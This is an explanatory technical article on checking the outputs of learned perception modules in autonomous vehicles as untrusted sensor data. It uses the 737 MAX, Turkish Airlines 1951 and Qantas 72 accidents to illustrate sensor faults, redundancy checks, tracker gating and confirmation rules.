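# Treating machine-learned perception outputs as untrusted sensor data

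## Accidents caused by unchecked sensor data, and what a perception module outputs

Cars, aircraft and robots that steer themselves depend on a perception module, software that turns camera images, laser scans and radar echoes into statements about the surroundings. It might report that a pedestrian is twenty metres ahead or that a lorry is braking. Today this module is usually a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from training examples rather than rules written by an engineer. Some of its statements are wrong, and the software that sets steering, brakes or thrust cannot identify the errors from the statements alone. Aviation has long had the same difficulty with ordinary sensors, and flight computers compare, limit and sometimes discard readings before using them. Treating perception outputs as untrusted sensor data means applying that practice to trained models. The errors at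 issue have natural causes, such as fog, an odd-looking vehicle or a gap in the training examples. Deliberate attacks on sensors or models are a separate subject.

Accident investigators have documented what happens when control software acts on a single reading that nothing has checked.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, losing most of its lift. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage. When the pilots fly by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle passes a threshold, a function named MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) turns the horizontal stabiliser, the movable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. In the version that Boeing first delivered, MCAS read only one vane. Each of the two flight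 control computers reads the vane on its own side, and only one computer runs MCAS on any given flight. The left computer runs it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternate.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, the difference stayed constant from the take-off run to the end of the flight. Once the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS commanded nose-down trim, moving the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The captain countered with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which stopped MCAS but also reset it. Five seconds later, with the measured angle still high, it trimmed the nose down again. The flight recorder logged at least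 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 opposing inputs from the crew. In the last minute the crew's inputs became shorter than the automatic ones, and the stabiliser moved gradually towards its nose-down limit. The aircraft dived into the sea about eleven minutes after take-off, killing everyone on board.

The left vane's readings conflicted throughout with those of the right vane and the cockpit instruments. The instruments showed a roughly level attitude and a fairly high speed, neither of which fits an aircraft on the edge of a stall.

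The aircraft's computers checked the vanes only by monitoring the electrical circuits inside each sensor. On earlier flights of the same aircraft, this monitoring caught a different left sensor that was giving an unreliable signal in cold air at altitude. The computer marked the airspeed and altitude that depended on that sensor as invalid and removed them from the captain's display. Mechanics in Denpasar then fitted a replacement. Its signal was electrically sound but 21 degrees off, and the flight recorder shows no sensor fault on either of the next two flights.

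The same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) covers the accident in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the preliminary findings (2019) gives readings shortly after take-off of 74.5 degrees from the left vane and 15.3 degrees from the right. MCAS acted on the left value, and all 157 people on board died. According to Boeing, the revised MCAS turns on only if both vanes agree, activates once per erroneous reading, and never exceeds what the pilots can override with the control column.

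False readings of this kind are rare. KNKT cites Boeing's count of 25 false stall warnings on the 737 over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. Failures in angle-of-attack sensing caused most of them.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951, 2009

A radio altimeter sends a radio signal to the ground and times the echo to measure the aircraft's height above the terrain. The Boeing 737-800 has two, left and right. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, normally reads the left one and switches to the right one only if the left altimeter's own computer labels its reading as faulty.

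The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reports that the left radio altimeter gave a height of −8 feet during the approach. According to an early statement by the Board, the reading jumped to that value when the aircraft was at 1,950 feet. The altimeter's computer labelled the value "normal". The autothrottle has a mode for the last moment before touchdown, which cuts the engines to idle when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are in a landing position and a few other conditions are met. The false reading met the height condition, the other conditions were also met, and both engines went to idle.

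The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, which was correct, and kept the aircraft on the glide path by continuing to raise the nose as the speed fell. The crew had selected 144 knots, but the speed was down to 107 knots when the stall warning went off at 460 feet above the ground. One of the pilots pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle was still engaged and pulled them back. By the time the crew had applied full thrust, the aircraft had stalled. It hit a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, killing nine people.

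The right radio altimeter contradicted the reading of −8 feet, and so did the pressure altimeters, which showed the aircraft well above the ground. The landing gear position was also evidence against the reading, because an aircraft at that height with its wheels up would be landing on its belly. This conflict set off a warning horn several times during the descent.

These false heights were far more common than false angles of attack. Data from the accident aircraft contain 148 of them over ten months and 1,143 flights. For the whole 737 fleet of that generation in 2008, Boeing estimated 2,075 cases in which the altimeter failed outright or a fault message appeared, and 456 in which it gave a wrong height without warning. On those figures, the altimeter's self-diagnosis missed about 18 per cent of the faults. The left altimeter's computer passed its self-test after the crash.

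### Sensor faults and the usual defences

Engineers classify the faults of ordinary sensors by how the error behaves over time. A stuck value stays the same while the measured quantity changes, as the −8 feet reading did for most of the approach. A bias is a constant offset, like the 21 degrees on the Lion Air vane, and a drift is an offset that grows slowly. Noise is random scatter around the true value. A spike is a large, brief error. In a dropout, the reading disappears or comes and goes.

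There are four standard defences:

- A validity flag is a label that the sensor's own electronics attach to a reading to mark it as usable or not.
- A range check rejects any value outside fixed limits.
- A comparison subtracts two readings of the same quantity and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.
- A median of three takes the middle one of three readings, so that a single wild value has almost no effect.

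The validity flag is a weak check because it only shows whether the electronics are working. They were working in both accidents, so it did not catch the bad readings. A range check did not reject the −8 feet reading either, because the altimeter's design range is −20 to 2,500 feet. The investigators point out that −8 feet cannot occur in reality, since valid readings with the aircraft on the ground lie between −2 and −6 feet. Tighter limits would have excluded it, as well as the 74.5 degrees on the Ethiopian aircraft, though perhaps not a 21-degree bias added to the angle of an ordinary climb.

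Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault in all three aircraft. A comparison needs a threshold and a confirmation time, which is how long the difference must persist before the system acts on it. The 737 MAX has an alert for when the two vanes differ by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds, and the Lion Air flight met that condition. The alert did not appear because the display software mistakenly enabled it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. For the 737-800, newer autothrottle software compares the two radio heights and blocks the landing mode if they differ by more than 20 feet. The Dutch investigators tested this software and found that it could not always prevent the unwanted mode.

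Comparing two readings can show that one is wrong, but not which one. A third reading makes it possible to tell. Suppose the Ethiopian aircraft had carried a third vane that read 15.6 degrees. The median of 74.5, 15.3 and 15.6 is 15.6, while their average is 35.1, which is useless. Flight computers with three sensors can still fail because of timing. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that this happened on Qantas flight 72 in 2008, when spikes that arrived 1.2 seconds apart got past the filter.

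### From image to object list

An altimeter outputs one number for one quantity. A perception module's output is harder to describe, and it is hard to check mostly because of how the module produces it.

Each type of sensor produces raw data in a different form. A camera image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for colour. A lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes to produce a point cloud, which is a list of many thousands of points in space, refreshed several times a second. A radar measures how far away a reflecting object is and how fast it is moving towards or away from the radar. None of these data are divided into objects. A car in a point cloud is a few hundred points on a surface, with nothing to mark them as belonging together.

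A detector finds objects using a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, people draw boxes around the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a large collection of images or scans and give each box a class. Training then adjusts the weights until the network's boxes come close to the human ones. In use, the network divides the scene into a grid and computes, for each cell, a score for every class and the position, size and orientation of a possible box. The software usually sorts lidar points into small cells first. With a single camera, the network must also infer distance, which the image does not contain, from cues such as apparent size and where the object meets the road.

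One scene yields thousands of candidate boxes, so most detectors thin them out in two steps. First they delete every box whose score is below a threshold. Then, among boxes that overlap heavily and so probably mark the same object, they keep only the one with the highest score. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Some newer detectors learn to output one box per object and skip the second step.

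A detector working frame by frame has no memory, and from a single camera image or lidar scan it gets no direct measurement of speed. A tracker supplies both. It keeps a track for each object, a record that links the detections of that object over time, and it updates the track with every frame:

- predicted position = last position + velocity × time step
- new position = predicted position + a × (detected position − predicted position)
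- new velocity = old velocity + (b ÷ time step) × (detected position − predicted position)

The constants a and b set how much a new detection changes the track. If a car is 38.3 metres ahead and the gap is shrinking by 3 metres a second, a tracker with a time step of 0.1 seconds predicts a gap of 38.0 metres. Suppose the detector then measures 38.4 metres. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the tracker updates the gap to 38.2 metres, shrinking by 2.6 metres a second. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which works the same way but recalculates the constants at each step from estimates of how uncertain the prediction and the detection are.

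The tracker first has to decide which detection belongs to which track. It uses a gate, a test that accepts a new detection only if it lies close enough to a track's predicted position. A detection that fits no track starts a new one, and the tracker drops a track that receives no detections for a while. Safety can depend on this bookkeeping. In the crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the test car's software lost its record of her movement whenever it changed its classification of her.

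The result is the object list. For a car travelling at 15 metres a second it might look like this (the values are invented):

| Track | Class | Distance ahead | Sideways position | Length × width × height | Velocity | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | car | 38.2 m | 0.2 m left | 4.5 × 1.8 × 1.5 m | 12.4 m/s, same direction | 0.96 |
| 21 | pedestrian | 24.0 m | 3.0 m right | 0.6 × 0.6 × 1.7 m | 1.4 m/s, to the left | 0.71 |

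The planner, the software that chooses the path and speed, normally works from this list and a map and does not receive the image. It extrapolates each object's motion, discards the paths that would lead to a collision, and picks the best of the rest. A controller then turns the chosen path into steering and braking. Here the car will cover the 24 metres to the pedestrian in 1.6 seconds. By then the pedestrian will have walked 2.2 metres to the left and will be in front of the right half of the car, so the planner has to brake. Stopping from 15 metres per second takes about 16 metres with hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. Braking must therefore begin within 8 metres, or roughly half a second, and any check on the pedestrian's entry has to finish before then.

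If the second row is missing, the planner has only one object to deal with, a car slowly getting closer, and no reason to brake. This error is a miss, meaning the module does not report a real object. A false detection is a row for an object that is not there, and it can make a car brake hard on an empty road.

### What "untrusted" means

Programmers call input untrusted when it comes from a source their code does not control, and they validate it before use. Likewise, a perception output is untrusted here if it must pass checks that do not rely on the perception module before the control system can use it. The term implies nothing about how often the module is wrong. The radio altimeters on the 737-800 were right on most flights, but the autothrottle still needed protection from their errors.

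Independence from the module is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. The same computer that produced the −8 feet value also labeled it "normal". The confidence score in an object list has the same weakness, since one network computes both the box and the score from the same data. A monitor, a separate component that decides whether an output may be used, can take the score into account but needs another basis for its decision, such as a different sensor or a physical limit.

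A module's earlier outputs provide a less independent check on its current output. Comparing each reading with those from the preceding second would have caught the left altimeter's jump from 1,950 feet to −8, but not the error in the Lion Air vane, which was off by the same 21 degrees from the take-off run onwards.

The check also has to be able to stop a bad output from reaching the controller. On the 737 MAX, a working disagreement alert would have shown the pilots a message, but MCAS would have kept trimming. The Dutch investigators found a similar gap in one make of autothrottle for the 737. The aircraft's altimeters could label a height as "non computed data", which should have kept every other system from using it, but the autothrottle used it anyway to enter the landing mode.

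## How errors of learned perception differ from sensor faults

The standard defences against bad sensor readings were developed for parts that break or drift. A trained model can produce a wrong object list while every part of the car is working. For example, the camera can deliver a sharp image and the computer can run the network without a fault, but the list still omits a cyclist who is clearly visible in the image. Typical causes are an object unlike anything in the training examples, an unusual viewing angle, or a background that resembles the object.

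| | Sensor fault | Error of learned perception |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A part breaks, ages or shifts, or its electronics fail | An unfamiliar or confusing scene; every part may be working |
| Warning | Often a fault flag, though some faults escape it | No fault flag; the confidence score comes from the same network and may be high |
| Duration | From a single spike to permanent, until someone repairs the part | As long as the view that causes it, from one frame to a whole encounter |
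| Dependence on scene content | Usually weak: a bent vane is wrong in any sky | Strong: distance, colour, background and partly hidden objects all matter |
| Repeatability across identical units | Wear and damage strike units separately | Units with the same weights tend to make the same error in the same scene |
| Listing in advance | Largely possible, part by part | Possible for the forms of error, but not for the scenes that trigger them |

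Some faults of ordinary systems also repeat across a fleet, as MCAS's reliance on a single vane did on every early 737 MAX. A sharper difference is that engineers can go through a camera or an altimeter part by part and list how each part can fail and with what effect, a procedure known as failure mode and effects analysis. A network has no such list of parts, because very many weights contribute to each output. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe the failures of complex detectors as difficult to characterise. They assume only that a detector errs consistently on very similar inputs, such as the same object seen twice in the same surroundings.

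### The forms of learned error

Although nobody can list the scenes that cause trouble, the errors themselves take only a few forms in the object list. Two of them are the miss and the false detection. Motro and Ghosh show an example of a false detection, in which a lidar detector reported a car beside the road where a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles stood together. The other forms are:

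- A wrong class gives a real object the wrong label. If the label for a cyclist is "pedestrian", the planner may expect walking pace.
- A flickering class changes from frame to frame, as it did for the pedestrian in Tempe.
- A position or velocity error puts the object in the wrong place or gives it the wrong motion.
- A merged object is one box around two things, and a split object is two boxes on one thing, such as a lorry and its trailer. Merging can come from the step that thins out overlapping boxes: if one pedestrian half hides another in a camera image, the software may delete the second box as a duplicate.

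How much an error matters depends on its size and on the traffic. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, put the critical size at about 1 metre for position and about 3 metres per second for speed. A position error of 1 metre is enough to place a car in the wrong lane or a pedestrian off the road. A large position error amounts to both a miss at the true location and a false detection at the reported one.

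The direction of the error also matters. In the object list shown earlier, the car ahead travels at 12.4 metres per second and the car behind it at 15, so the gap is closing. If the module reported 15.4 instead of 12.4, the gap would seem to be growing and the planner would have no reason to slow down. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) therefore groups velocity and distance errors with misses if they make a dangerous scene look safe, and with false detections if they make a safe scene look dangerous.

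Most perception errors have little effect on driving. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores false detections by how much speed a car would lose because of them, and missed objects by how hard it would have to brake. On two public driving datasets, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the thresholds the researchers chose for a critical error.

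Researchers disagree about how dangerous false detections are. Buerkle and colleagues treat them as a comfort problem because they cause needless braking. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights and found that phantom objects significantly raised the odds of a collision, as did missed objects. The setting probably explains part of the difference, because a car that stops for a phantom object in the middle of a junction is in the path of crossing traffic, whereas on an empty road it would only lose time.

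### Why a miss is the hardest error to check

Range checks, comparisons and medians all need a reported value. A false detection provides one, so a monitor can check whether the lidar returned any points from the reported location. When the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no value to check, and the object list looks the same as it would if no pedestrian were there.

Missing data from an ordinary sensor is easier to notice than an object missed by a learned detector. A radio altimeter should report a height several times a second, so a gap in its signal is a sign of trouble. A detector's object list has no expected length, and most places around a car have no object to list, so a missing entry can look normal.

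A monitor can find an object the detector missed only if it has its own basis for expecting that object. One basis is earlier detections. If an object was being tracked a moment ago and nothing could have hidden it since, its disappearance is suspicious. This fails for an object that the detector has never reported, such as a type of vehicle absent from the training data. The other basis is a second source of measurements, which Buerkle and colleagues consider necessary for verifying both misses and false detections. Their monitor divides the ground around the car into a grid and marks the cells where lidar points show an obstacle. A marked cell that no reported object covers indicates a miss. The monitor has to search all of the car's surroundings for misses, but it can check for a false detection at the location the detector reported.

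### Errors that last for many frames

Suppose a detector misses a certain pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But if the misses happen because the pedestrian's coat matches the wall behind, the coat and the wall will still be there a tenth of a second later. One miss then makes the next almost certain, and the chance of three in a row stays close to 1 per cent.

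A simple model covers the cases in between. Suppose the detector still misses the pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames overall, but each miss has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The chance of missing three consecutive frames is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 per cent. At ten frames a second, a run of three or more misses would begin about every two minutes on average, compared with once in 28 hours if frames were independent. A benchmark that counts missed frames would give the same miss rate in both cases.

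Measurements support, with some qualification, the idea that misses come in runs. *Following the Flow* (2026) records frame-by-frame hits and misses for small objects seen by event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of whole images. The older detectors it compares responded in bursts, with short stretches of good detection between frequent poor ones. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (2019) assumes that a detector is equally likely to find an object in every frame, which implies a particular spread of delays before the first detection. The measured delays roughly matched that spread except among the longest delays, which matter most to a braking car.

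Trackers commonly treat a detector's misses in successive frames as independent. Motro and Ghosh calculate the effect for a car that has been tracked for some time and has a 99.9 per cent probability of being real, using a detector that misses it in 5 per cent of frames. After three misses in a row, a tracker that treats them as independent lowers the probability to about 11 per cent, because three chance misses of a real car would be very unlikely. A tracker that allows for the car being temporarily undetectable keeps the probability at 87.5 per cent.

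The same assumption of independence makes weak false detections look real. In a simplified calculation, a tracker that treats detections as independent assigns a 99.8 per cent probability that an object exists after four successive detections with a confidence score of only 0.15. All four may be the same error repeated, as when the detector mistook a bicycle and some poles for a car. Such errors tend to vanish when the viewing angle changes.

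Motro and Ghosh then built a tracker that keeps a record of suspected false objects and tested it on ten driving scenes with 281 vehicles. The overall tracking score rose from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong lidar detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a weaker one. Their allowance for persistent misses added only 0.2 and 1.3 points, respectively. They suggest that the tracker already accounted for many misses by working out which objects were hidden from view.

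Tracking can fill only short gaps in detection. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, keeps a confirmed object in its output for up to two frames in which the detector misses it. Without this rule, a single miss can remove the object until it has enough new detections. Extending the limit to five or eight frames lowered accuracy because boxes remained after their objects had gone.

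*Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) measured how well trackers cope with longer gaps in detection, using lidar recordings from a robot moving among pedestrians on a university campus. It gave seven trackers identical detections and counted how often each still had the right person in the right place after one second without a detection. The best tracker did so in 45.4 per cent of cases, the second best in 37.0 per cent, and the other five in less than 1 per cent each. A version given the pedestrians' true identities and movements reached 86.8 per cent, so most of the shortfall came from wrong guesses about where people had gone and from rules that end a track early.

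Position errors persist too. To imitate a detector's errors, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados shift each box by a fixed offset and add a smaller random jitter, about 10 and 3 centimetres respectively in their most severe setting. Averaging over several frames reduces the jitter but not the offset. Similarly, a reported speed that jumps by 3 metres per second between two frames implies an impossible acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, but a speed that is wrong by the same amount in every frame produces no such jump.

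### Statistical models of perception errors

Researchers who want to know how a car copes with such errors need a way to produce realistic ones. Simulating a camera or lidar in full physical detail is slow and still imperfect. A perception error model skips the sensor and the network and describes only the difference between their output and reality:

perceived world = true world + error

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a model of perception errors with three components: how errors develop over time, how they vary with the object's position around the car, and how conditions such as light and fog change them.

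In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted a model of this kind to data. They ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on 1,000 recorded 20-second scenes and compared its object lists with human annotations made twice a second. They divided the car's surroundings into zones 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep, and sorted the objects in each zone into four levels of visibility. Each combination of zone and visibility has seven parameters. Two are the probabilities that a detected object stays detected and that a missed object reappears. These define a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The other five are the two averages, two spreads and correlation of a bell curve that describes the position error in distance and angle.

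The model then replaced the sensors in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian stepped into the road in front of the car. With errors fitted to the camera alone, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2 per cent of 500 runs. With errors fitted to lidar, or to camera, lidar and radar together, it never came that close. The camera version's position errors were so large that the driving software failed to predict the collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this problem, because the camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others.

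Nascimento and colleagues point out that some error models compute each error from an object that exists in the simulated scene, so they can miss or displace objects but may never add a false one. A random process also cannot reproduce the link between an error and a particular scene. If a simulated car passes the same oddly shaped trailer ten times, a Markov chain may miss it on one pass and detect it on the next, while the real detector might miss it every time. Error models are therefore better for testing how a planner handles typical errors than for finding which scenes cause them. Engineers also use them to inject errors when testing a complete system.

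### A taxonomy of camera, lidar and radar faults

Learned perception adds its own errors to those of the sensors that feed it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, November 2026) sorts faults in all three sensor modalities into five categories by root cause. Exteroceptive sensors measure the car's surroundings rather than the car itself.

| Category | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
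|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens, dead pixels | Ageing laser, worn scanner | Weakened amplifier, failed antenna elements |
| Environmental | Glare, raindrops, fog | Fog, dirt on the window, light from other lidars | Water or dust on the cover, ghost objects from indirect reflections |
| Calibration | Wrong lens correction, shifted mounting | Distance bias, shifted mounting | Beam pointing off its axis |
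| Software | Failed colour processing, dropped frames | Lost data packets, frames out of order | Late target lists, failed suppression of interference |
| Synergistic (combined) | Cracked lens with condensation | Worn scanner in fog | Heat-warped housing with indirect reflections |

Possenti and colleagues constructed the combined faults by pairing single ones, so the combined-fault row shows possible failures rather than observed ones. They also class each fault by duration, following the vehicle safety standard ISO 26262. A permanent fault lasts until someone repairs it, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a transient one occurs once and disappears. The duration determines how long a monitor must run before it can recognise the fault.

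Several of these faults leave each sensor's data looking normal. A calibration offset, for example, arises when vibration, heat or a knock shifts a sensor slightly from the position the software assumes. If a lidar turns by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres to the side, close to the critical size given by Buerkle and colleagues. The point cloud and the camera image are both still sharp, and the offset shows only when the two are compared. Giving less weight to the sensor with poorer data, as systems that combine sensors often do, does not help because neither sensor has poor data.

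Frozen and late frames make a detector's output out of date. If a camera driver crashes and the system still receives the last good image, the detector keeps finding the same objects in the same places with the same confidence scores. If a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second, an accurate frame that arrives 0.4 seconds late shows the obstacle 6 metres too far away. Possenti and colleagues recommend checking timestamps and frame order for these faults, comparing modalities to check calibration, and monitoring health indicators for each sensor to catch hardware and environmental faults.

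The taxonomy's software category covers the code inside the sensor and deliberately excludes errors of the network that interprets the data. Safety standards make a similar distinction. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but perform inadequately for the situation. An undamaged detector that misses an object falls under ISO 21448.

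### What carries over from sensor engineering

Checks on the content of an output transfer best from sensor faults to learned perception. A reported car speed of 90 metres per second is implausible whether a radar fault or a network produced it. Timestamp checks and comparisons with other sensors also apply whatever the cause. Confirmation times still help against brief errors, but a persistent false detection will outlast any confirmation time short enough to leave room for braking.

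Self-tests can find faults in the cameras and computers, but they can't check whether the network's output is correct. A self-test can confirm that the computer has loaded the right weights and multiplies correctly, but both are usually true when the network misses an object.

Past failure rates are a less reliable guide to future ones for learned perception than for sensors. Boeing's count of false stall warnings gives a fair idea of what to expect from the next million flight hours, because the vanes continue to work in much the same conditions. A detector's miss rate depends on the roads where it was measured as well as on the detector. Piazzoni and colleagues found that the chance of detection changed with distance, direction and visibility even within one dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore. That dataset cannot be used to determine the miss rate on a snowbound mountain road.

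Learned errors also need a different kind of repair. Replacing a faulty sensor with a sound one restores the original behaviour, but replacing the computer does not fix a learned error, because the new one runs the same weights. Developers have to add examples of the scene and retrain the model. Retraining also changes the weights that produce every other output, so they must then retest the scenes that the old version handled correctly.

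## Checking an output against physical limits and earlier outputs

A monitor without a second sensor can still check an output against the outputs just before it and against physical limits. Flight computers have long done both. An accident in 2008 showed that such a check can have a flaw that designers, reviewers and test pilots all miss.

### Qantas flight 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. Each of its three air data units sent the flight control computers its own angle-of-attack reading. One unit began sending spikes among its correct values. Two minutes later the aircraft pitched nose down, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, counted at least 119 injured, 12 of them seriously.

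With three values, the obvious defence is to use the median. Airbus did so for most quantities but not for the angle of attack, because of where the vanes sat. Vane 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and vanes 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, vanes 2 and 3 could both be wrong by the same amount and outvote the correct vane 1. The computers therefore used the average of values 1 and 2 for control and kept value 3 for comparison. ATSB sets out the algorithm, which comes down to five steps:

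1. Every 40 milliseconds, the computer reads the three values and finds their median.
2. If one value stays too far from the median for more than 1 second, the computer rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
3. Otherwise it averages values 1 and 2 and limits how fast the average may change.
4. If value 1 or value 2 jumps too far from the median, the computer ignores the current values and holds the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
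5. When the 1.2 seconds are over, it averages the current values 1 and 2 and uses the result for one sample, with no rate limit and no comparison with the median. It then returns to step 3.

A single spike does no harm, because it is over before the hold ends. A spike that lasts longer than a second leads to rejection under step 2. The hole is a pair of spikes, each shorter than a second, with the second one present at the moment the hold ends. Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down in a simulator with these values:

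| Time after first spike begins | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value used for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 s | 50.6° at first, then normal | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | about 26° |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26° |
| After 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | falling slowly from 26° |

An angle of 26 degrees would mean the wing was about to stall. Two protective functions responded, one adding 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and the other 6. The rate limit, which was meant to slow false changes, then made things worse by slowing the return to the true value. The two functions stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the pitch.

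The system also had a range check that switched the computers to a simpler mode, without the first of the two protections, if the value used for control went outside −10 to +30 degrees. The spike of 50.6 degrees was far outside that range, but the check applied to the average of the spike and a correct value, which was 26 degrees.

Each computer had two channels, one that computed the commands and one that repeated the computation and compared the results. Separate teams had programmed the two channels, which protects against coding mistakes, but the flaw was in the specification that both teams used. The channels eventually disagreed because their clocks were not synchronised and they picked up the spike at slightly different moments. About two seconds after the pitch-down began, this disagreement disqualified the first computer from controlling the elevators. Another computer took over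 with the same algorithm, and a second pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

Airbus added the hold after a test flight in December 1991, when an earlier version of the algorithm rejected vane 1 even though it was right and the other two were wrong. Airbus set the hold at 1.2 seconds, which it judged to be the longest time the aircraft could safely manoeuvre on a remembered value. The safety assessment of the new design concluded that the algorithm could cope with spikes from a single unit. Tests did not include two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, since nobody had a reason to try them. That combination occurred once in over 28 million flight hours. ATSB concluded that engineers would probably have found the flaw by working through every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, and especially in the transitions between modes.

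Several simple checks would have fixed this flaw, including a rate limit or range check on each value before averaging, or a comparison with the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose to the horizon. The angle of attack is the pitch minus the angle of the flight path. With the nose about 2 degrees up, an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees would mean that the aircraft was descending at about 48 degrees below the horizontal. According to ATSB (2011), Airbus's new algorithm has no hold. It also checks each value for oscillation and, if it finds any, rejects that unit for the rest of the flight.

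### Prediction and the gate

A tracker has modes much like those of the A330 algorithm. It accepts detections that agree with its prediction and ignores those that do not, moving the object along its predicted path in the meantime. The test for agreement is called the gate.

The gate starts from the innovation, which is the difference between the detected position and the predicted one. An innovation of 1.5 metres is alarming if the detector is normally accurate to 10 centimetres and unremarkable if it is accurate to 2 metres, so the gate scales it by the expected uncertainty:

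- y = detected position − predicted position
- S = uncertainty of the prediction + uncertainty of the detection
- d² = yᵀS⁻¹y

Here y is a list with one number per dimension, and S is a matrix of variances (squared standard deviations) and correlations. If the errors in the two dimensions are uncorrelated, the last line is (y₁/σ₁)² + (y₂/σ₂)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. The tracker accepts the detection if d² is below a limit.

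Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in each of two dimensions and the detector has one of 0.4 metres. The variances sum to 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so the combined standard deviation is 0.5 metres. A detection 1.5 metres to the side of the prediction gives d² = (1.5/0.5)² = 9.

If the errors follow a bell curve and S is right, d² follows a chi-square distribution. In two dimensions, the chance that a correct detection exceeds a limit t is e^(−t/2), so a limit of 9.21 keeps 99 per cent of correct detections and a limit of 5.99 keeps 95 per cent. The detection in the example passes the first limit and fails the second. Neither limit is right in general, because lowering the limit from 9.21 to 5.99 lets in fewer false detections but rejects five times as many correct ones.

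The gate also widens when detections are missing, because the prediction becomes less certain. If the prediction's standard deviation grows from 0.3 to 1 metre during a gap, the combined standard deviation becomes 1.08 metres, and the 99 per cent gate reaches 3.3 metres from the prediction instead of 1.5. That is nearly the width of a lane, so the tracker could assign a neighbouring car's detection to the track. Once the tracker drops the track, it has nothing to compare the next detection with. The A330 computers were in the same position at the end of the hold.

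### Confirmation over several frames

Because a new track has no history, many trackers keep it provisional until the detector has found the object in at least M of N successive frames. If the detector reports the object in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the chance of confirmation within the N frames is

P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from M to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of N. The table compares a real object that the detector finds in 90 per cent of frames with a false detection that appears at a given spot in 5 per cent. It assumes ten frames a second and counts the delay from the first detection.

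| Rule | Real object confirmed | False detection confirmed | Delay | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.73% | 0.1 to 0.2 s | 3 to 6 m |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% | 0.2 to 0.4 s | 6 to 12 m |
| 6 of 10 | 99.8% | 0.0003% | 0.5 to 0.9 s | 15 to 27 m |

The low rates in the false-detection column depend on errors being independent from frame to frame. A learned error often lasts as long as the view that causes it, as described in the previous section. If the detector mistakes a roadside object for a car in 90 per cent of frames, the column for real objects applies instead, and every rule in the table will confirm the false detection.

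The distance a car travels while confirming a detection is no longer available for braking. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 64.3 metres to stop. If the detector first reports a stationary obstacle at 70 metres, the car has 5.7 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.19 seconds. Even the quickest 3-of-5 confirmation takes longer than that, so a car that waits for it before braking cannot stop in time.

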